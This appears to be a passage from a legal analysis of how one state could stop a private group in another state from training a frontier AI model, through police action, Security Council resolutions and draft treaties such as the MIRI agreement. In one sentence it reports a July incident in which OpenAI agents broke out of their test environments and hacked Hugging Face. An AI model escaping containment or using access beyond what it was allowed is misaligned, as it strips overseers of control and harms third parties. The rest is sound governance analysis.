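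The ICRC's experts agreed that an attacker may not shoot munitions workers on their way to work, although the workers' deaths may be lawful if they are inside the factory when it is bombed. If the warehouse became a military objective, its staff would face the same risk during their shifts. They would still count as civilians when A weighed the expected harm.

Under the law, whether developers can be targeted depends on what they are doing in the conflict, but there is also a moral argument for targeting them based on their responsibility for a threat. *Assassination*, a study of attacks on nuclear scientists, notes that some just war theories would treat civilians responsible for an unjust threat partly as soldiers. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone might say that its builders are more responsible for such a threat than any munitions worker. If blame were enough in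 law, any government could lawfully kill foreign scientists whose work it condemned.

### Arrest, detention and lethal force

If B let A's officers join a raid, the officers would have to treat the forty as suspects. Under the UN's 1990 principles on the use of firearms, police may shoot only to counter a grave threat to life or a threat of serious injury, and may kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. They should identify themselves and give a warning before shooting, unless doing so would be too dangerous or clearly pointless.

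Suppose one of the forty developers ran from the building with the model on a laptop. In *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect who threatens nobody and has committed no violent crime, even if the suspect will otherwise escape. The officers could chase the developer and seize the laptop, but could not shoot to stop the developer from escaping with a copy of the model.

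The decision would be harder if officers believed that a developer was about to launch an attack on hospitals with one keystroke. The European Court considered a similar fear in *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish armed group, because they believed the three could set off a car bomb by remote control. The three had no detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this, but found that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the planners had not allowed for their intelligence being wrong. A's commanders would likewise need to plan for the model being harmless, and they could reduce the danger by cutting the building's internet connection before anyone went in.

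The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires officers to tell suspects why they are being arrested and to bring anyone facing a criminal charge promptly before a judge. In *Brogan v. United Kingdom* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights held that four days and six hours was too long to hold a terrorism suspect without bringing him before a judge. A judge in B would also ask what crime the forty had committed, and on the original facts they had committed none.

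In a war between A and B, the Fourth Geneva Convention would let A intern some civilians without trial, but only for serious security reasons and with regular reviews. A might argue that a developer who knew how to rebuild the model was too dangerous to release. The same reasoning would let A hold almost any skilled AI researcher until the war ended.

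## Draft treaties and Security Council resolutions

State B can refuse most of what state A asks, because B has no law against the training and international law does not clearly require one. A UN Security Council resolution or a new treaty could change that. The Council can give orders to all 193 UN members, including those that object. A treaty can go into much more detail but binds only the states that join it.

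### What the Security Council can order

The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A binding decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it.

The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Before using them, it must find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as embargoes and asset freezes. If it thinks these would not be enough, Article 42 lets it authorise military action. Members must carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives their Charter duties priority over their duties under other treaties.

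That priority mattered after the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. A treaty on aviation crimes let Libya try the two Libyan suspects itself, but in March 1992 the Council ordered Libya to surrender them. Libya asked the International Court of Justice to intervene, and the court refused because the Council's order appeared to override the treaty. The Council could likewise order B to close the warehouse, whatever B's own law allows.

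The Security Council can treat something nobody intended as a threat to the peace. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, which supports the argument that the risk of an AI accident could qualify. But Ebola had already killed more than 2,000 people, and the Council used no Chapter VII powers against it. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls the question of how AI fits Article 39 underdeveloped. No court routinely reviews the Council's findings, so in practice any situation can qualify if nine members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it.

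### Resolutions 1373 and 1540

Most Chapter VII resolutions deal with one country or conflict. Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after Al-Qaida's attacks on the United States, applied to every state and had no end date. It ordered governments to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) credits it with building the Council's counter-terrorism machinery, which includes a committee that monitors what states do. The resolution did not define terrorism, so governments could apply their new laws to peaceful opponents.

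Resolution 1540 of April 2004 is a closer model for AI because it tries to keep dangerous technology from private groups. Two months earlier, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries, which he had done through a private network of dealers. The resolution requires every state to:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them
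- pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use these weapons, or to attempt, assist or finance any of this
- keep track of related materials, guard them, and control their export

Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) gave governments six months to report to a new committee on what they had done to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. Two years later, 62 states had still not sent a first report. By 2022 all but a handful had, but a report can list laws that nobody enforces. Many states still have gaps, especially in their controls on biological materials. The committee offers advice and arranges technical help, but it cannot punish anyone.

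The resolution also does not authorise any state to attack a private group abroad. Britain, one of its supporters, said before the vote that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision. If an AI resolution followed this model, state A could complain that state B had failed to pass a law, but it could not raid the warehouse.

### The complaint that the Council was legislating

India objected to Resolution 1540 in 2004, saying that the Security Council was taking on the power to make laws for the whole world. Pakistan, which sat on the Council at the time and eventually voted in favour, argued that a body of fifteen states was not representative enough to do this. A government normally decides whether to accept a new treaty, often after asking its parliament. Resolution 1540 gave the 178 or so governments outside the Council no such choice, while the permanent members could have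 vetoed any part they disliked.

Defenders of the resolution reply that states gave the Council broad powers when they joined the UN, and that Article 41 does not limit which peaceful measures it may order. A treaty would also have taken years, and the states with the weakest controls might not have joined. Governments have since largely accepted the result. The Council has extended the committee's mandate until 2032, and in 2014 it legislated again by ordering states to punish people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups.

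The complaint would be stronger against an AI resolution, because a rule on training would affect a large civilian industry, whereas hardly anyone has a lawful use for a nerve agent. Countries that had no say in the rule would also have to pay for the inspectors.

### An AI version of Resolution 1540

Copying the structure would be the easy part. The Council would find that unauthorised frontier development by private groups threatens the peace, order every state to make it a crime, require controls on large clusters of chips, and set up a committee to receive reports.

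The definitions would be harder. Resolution 1540 describes a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If the AI version used those words, B could protect the forty people by licensing them. The resolution would therefore have to set minimum conditions for a licence, such as outside testing and secure storage of the model, which would also apply to OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would also need a limit on training compute that somebody could lower as algorithms improved. Council committees normally work by consensus, so if the committee set the limit, any one of the fifteen members could block a change.

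A narrower resolution would be easier to agree on. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested to the Council that countries start with agreements all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Resolution 1540 arguably already contains that ban for private groups, because it covers developing such weapons by any method. Repeating the ban for AI might prompt governments to update their laws, but it would not affect the warehouse, where nobody is making a weapon.

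### What the UN has done about AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). At another debate in September 2025, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, warned that politics was "about to be flooded with super-powerful AI" (summarised in the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*). In December 2025, Slovenia, Denmark, Greece and France, the only one of the four with a veto, issued a joint statement on AI's potential and risks, which the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes. In March 2026, Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) found that divisions, particularly among the permanent members, had limited the Council's ability to agree on formal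 texts.

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. The meeting followed a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's remit. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

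The five governments with a veto disagreed, as 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, reported.

| Permanent member | Position on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | States should write common rules within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent |
| China | States should cooperate and give development and security equal weight |
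| Russia | Each state should decide its own controls, and talks should be between governments and by consensus |
| United States | Rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to press pause |

The American speaker, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China is more open to international oversight if it takes place within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

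These positions make a general limit on AI development very unlikely to pass. A resolution aimed only at unlicensed private groups is more likely to pass. It would leave licensing to each government, as Russia wants, and it fits with existing US efforts to keep advanced chips away from certain buyers. It would also suit countries whose companies lead the field, so other governments might suspect the motives behind it.

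The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, can only make recommendations. In 2025 it created the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In its 2026 general debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that, at a Council debate on 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to use the two new bodies to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and ways to verify risks. The panel could give the Council the technical evidence for a resolution, but neither the panel nor the Dialogue can tell B what to do.

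### What the MIRI agreement would require at home

Draft treaties go much further than anything the Security Council has discussed. Scher and colleagues published the most detailed one in November 2025. Its first article requires each member to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction, and a later article forbids members to let anyone there exceed the treaty's training limits. A state that promises to prevent something breaks that promise if it happens, even if the state made the reasonable effort that due diligence requires.

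If B joined, the forty people would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site for any training run above 10²² FLOP, which the warehouse reaches in three and a half hours. They would also have to submit their training code and data. The inspectors would allow only techniques on an approved list. If B discovered an illegal run, it would have to stop and report it.

B would also have 120 days to put the warehouse's chips, and every other cluster above the treaty's size limit, in declared facilities. This deadline conflicts with the drafters' search plan, which allows up to two years to find the smallest clusters. The group could keep ownership of its chips and use them remotely for permitted work. Inspectors, cameras and power readings would show whether the chips were training a model, and if nobody could tell, B would have to switch the chips off. B would send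 an updated register every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before any chips moved, and count broken chips as working until officials had watched them being destroyed.

The research rules would help governments deal with the collective in fifteen countries. Scher and colleagues imagine a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their ban would cover each part of this arrangement, so each of the three governments would have to stop the part in its own country. Each member would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, impose the penalties, and receive reports from people who discover a forbidden method by accident. Scher and colleagues also cite a gentler precedent, an international centre that from 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills.

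The draft would protect anyone who gives credible information in good faith, including employees, suppliers and officials, as well as their families. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevents an informant from speaking. Members would provide travel documents and asylum. Scher and colleagues considered cash rewards but left them out because governments might see them as payment for betraying one's country.

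Under the MIRI draft, any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. The host could reject individual inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. The draft follows the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention but makes inspections easier to block, because both the United States and China would have to approve each one. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No state has ever requested one, which suggests governments find the step awkward even when the rules make inspections hard to block.

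### Article XII step by step

Article XII, on Protective Actions, lets any member act if there is "credible evidence" that a state or another actor, inside or outside the treaty, is carrying out activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or imminently intends to. The member does not need the Executive Council's prior approval, but its action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

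A member should first try milder steps, such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". That exception could cover almost any training run, because every run has an end date.

The permitted actions include hacking to sabotage the project, seizing or intercepting chips, disabling particular facilities, and military strikes on AI hardware. The article does not permit killing people for working on the project. Members must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This standard is looser than the proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict, which A would still have to obey.

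The attacker must publish a statement when the attack begins, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the protective purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, set out the conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once the target meets them. The action must end when the coalition certifies that the work has ceased, when the chips have been verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. Members may not use a Protective Action to overthrow a government, take resources or annex land.

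Other members agree not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate. The Executive Council then reviews the action. If it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, the council can impose extra monitoring on the attacker, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it. The article does not provide compensation for owners, such as hospitals, whose computers are bombed by mistake.

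### Who decides, and the 2023 alternative

An earlier version of the November draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article XII is nearly identical in both versions, but the earlier one distributes power very differently. All members would meet each year, with one vote each, and elect ten of the fifteen members of the Executive Council. The Security Council's five permanent members would hold the other seats, without a veto. Under the November draft, the United States and China could each block any decision.

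Scher and colleagues argue that the change reflects who leads in AI and makes decisions faster. It also makes the agreement easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it is much worse for B. Under the earlier draft, B could vote for council members and stand for election itself. The November draft lets the two powers amend the entire agreement without B's consent, and B could avoid the amendments only by leaving.

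Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a more conventional treaty two years before either draft.

| | MIRI agreement (November 2025) | Version with the book (2025) | Compute-cap treaty (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing body | United States and China at first | Fifteen members, ten of them elected | None yet, but members must negotiate to create an agency |
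| Approval of a challenge inspection | Both powers | Majority vote | Left to a later protocol |
| Models above 10²⁴ FLOP | No new training, but existing models may stay in use | Same | No training, possession or use |
| Force against a private group | Allowed as a last resort | Allowed as a last resort | Not mentioned |

Miotti's treaty would regulate developers starting at 10²¹ FLOP, a threshold the warehouse would reach in about twenty minutes. Members would have to practise stopping a training run. If they suspected a person or group of developing highly dangerous AI, they would have to investigate credible threats and report the suspicion to the Security Council.

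This design fits existing law better because it leaves decisions about force to the Security Council, which the UN Charter put in charge of them. But the Council might receive the report and do nothing. The ban on possession would also be very hard to enforce against people who have already downloaded models above the limit.

### States that do not join

The basic rule, in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If A and a hundred other countries joined the MIRI agreement and B did not, B could go on allowing the training.

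A treaty rule can bind states that haven't joined the treaty if states generally follow the rule because they believe the law requires it. Denmark and the Netherlands made this argument against West Germany, which had signed but not ratified a treaty on dividing the seabed. In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), the International Court of Justice accepted the principle but found too little state practice to bind West Germany. A new AI ban would also have too little state practice behind it for years. Even if the ban later became binding on other states outside the treaty, a state that had objected consistently from the start might stay exempt.

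Under Article XII, the parties nonetheless claim authority over non-members. Their promise not to treat a strike as aggression binds only them, so B, as a non-member, would keep its right not to be attacked. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the ban on force also overrides anything A had agreed with its partners.

The draft tries to avoid this problem by stating that states already have a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and that the speed of the threat "may require pre-emptive actions". Few governments accept the use of force against a danger so far from an actual attack, and the treaty's members cannot settle that dispute by writing their own view into the treaty. If almost every country joined and acted on this reading for years, it might change how lawyers understand the Charter, but the first strikes would come long before that.

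The precedents that Scher and colleagues list do not establish that such measures would be lawful. One is Operation Desert Fox, in which the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The two governments relied on earlier Security Council resolutions, but Russia and China rejected that justification. The drafters say they cite precedents to show that such measures are feasible, which is a weaker claim than that they are lawful.

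Force against a member is a closer legal question, because B would have consented in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But such consent can lead to disputes over what was agreed. A 1960 treaty gave Greece, Turkey and Britain a right to "take action" to protect the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by Greece's military government. Cyprus denied that the treaty allowed force, and Turkish troops are still there. Article XII is much clearer about what it permits, and it prohibits permanent occupation. Lawyers would still dispute whether B could withdraw its consent after the aircraft had taken off.

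B would also find it hard to leave. A member must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. Scher and colleagues add that a former member would remain open to Protective Actions. Its earlier consent would be a weak basis for bombing it after it had left. They suggest that worried governments could instead install switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters without an air strike.

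### Abuse, verification and political will

A government could use Article XII to cripple a foreign competitor and claim to be acting for protection. Scher and colleagues answer that states would intervene against a dangerous project whether or not a treaty mentioned it, so it is better to write down the limits. Their point has some merit, because other governments could check the attacker's conduct against the public statement. But the treaty would also remove the fear of retaliation by other members, which is one of the main restraints on states today. Requiring outside approval before any strike, except in a true emergency, would be a better safeguard than a review afterwards.

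Verification is another difficulty because the United States and China would each have to trust that the other has not hidden any chips. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is cheating. Their draft would therefore let both run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body learns. Other members might worry about showing their military computers to the two rivals. Scher and colleagues allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, though they admit that unequal treatment might look unfair. Secure chips that inspectors could monitor remotely would help, but Scher and colleagues think these need another two to five years of development.

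The agreement also depends on almost every country joining. The drafters estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, another developer might catch up within a couple of years. The drafters hope to bring in other countries by offering access to chips, which members could not sell to non-members, and by sanctioning countries that refuse to join.

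*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history, and some of the lessons are discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, which would have removed the veto over punishing violators. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead and rejected it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop weapons from spreading. One of the reviewed works concludes that a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers see a similar benefit in restraint. Critics also say that a club of advanced states would entrench global inequality, and a council of two would be an extreme example of such a club.

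Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 for such a treaty. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with joint declarations, then secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Some early steps have begun. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. However, the two countries give up very little by sharing news of accidents, while a ban on training would require them to give up the technology they are competing over.

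### State B under each route

The table assumes that A has joined the treaty and that the Council has adopted an AI version of Resolution 1540.

| Question | Council resolution | Treaty, B a member | Treaty, B not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must B stop the training? | Yes, if the group does not meet the resolution's licensing conditions | Yes | No |
| Can outsiders inspect the warehouse? | Only if B agrees or the Council orders it | Yes, if the United States and China agree | Only if B agrees |
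| May A sabotage or bomb the warehouse? | Only if the Council authorises it | Perhaps, as a last resort, if B's advance consent is valid | No more than it may today |

A resolution would bind B but would not by itself bind the forty people, who would be committing no crime until B passed a law. Adopting a resolution and then passing a law could take too long. President George W. Bush proposed what became Resolution 1540 in September 2003, seven months before the Council adopted it, and states then had six months to report. On that schedule, the group would finish its five-month run long before the reports were due. The Council could act faster on this one project if no permanent member protected B, but B might still delay. Libya surrendered the Lockerbie suspects in 1999, seven years after the Council's order.

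If B continued to refuse, the Council could authorise other states to act. In 2008 it let countries working with Somalia's government pursue pirates into Somali waters. Authorising states to raid the warehouse without B's consent would be a bigger step, but it would make the raid lawful without anyone having to show that the group had attacked A.

If B had joined the treaty, A could challenge B on the first day of training. B would have five days to explain, and inspectors could enter the building a day after the United States and China approved a visit. That would leave more than a week before the run reached 10²⁴ FLOP, enough time for B's police to switch off the computers. An airstrike during that week would fail the treaty's last-resort test. If B's government openly backed the group and locked the inspectors out, A would have a much better argument under Article XII.

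If B stayed outside the treaty, A could still refuse to sell it chips, deny visas to the forty and ask the Security Council for help. A could have taken most of these steps before the treaty, but they would hurt B more with a hundred countries taking them together. B might then agree to join and close the warehouse in exchange for chips for its universities.
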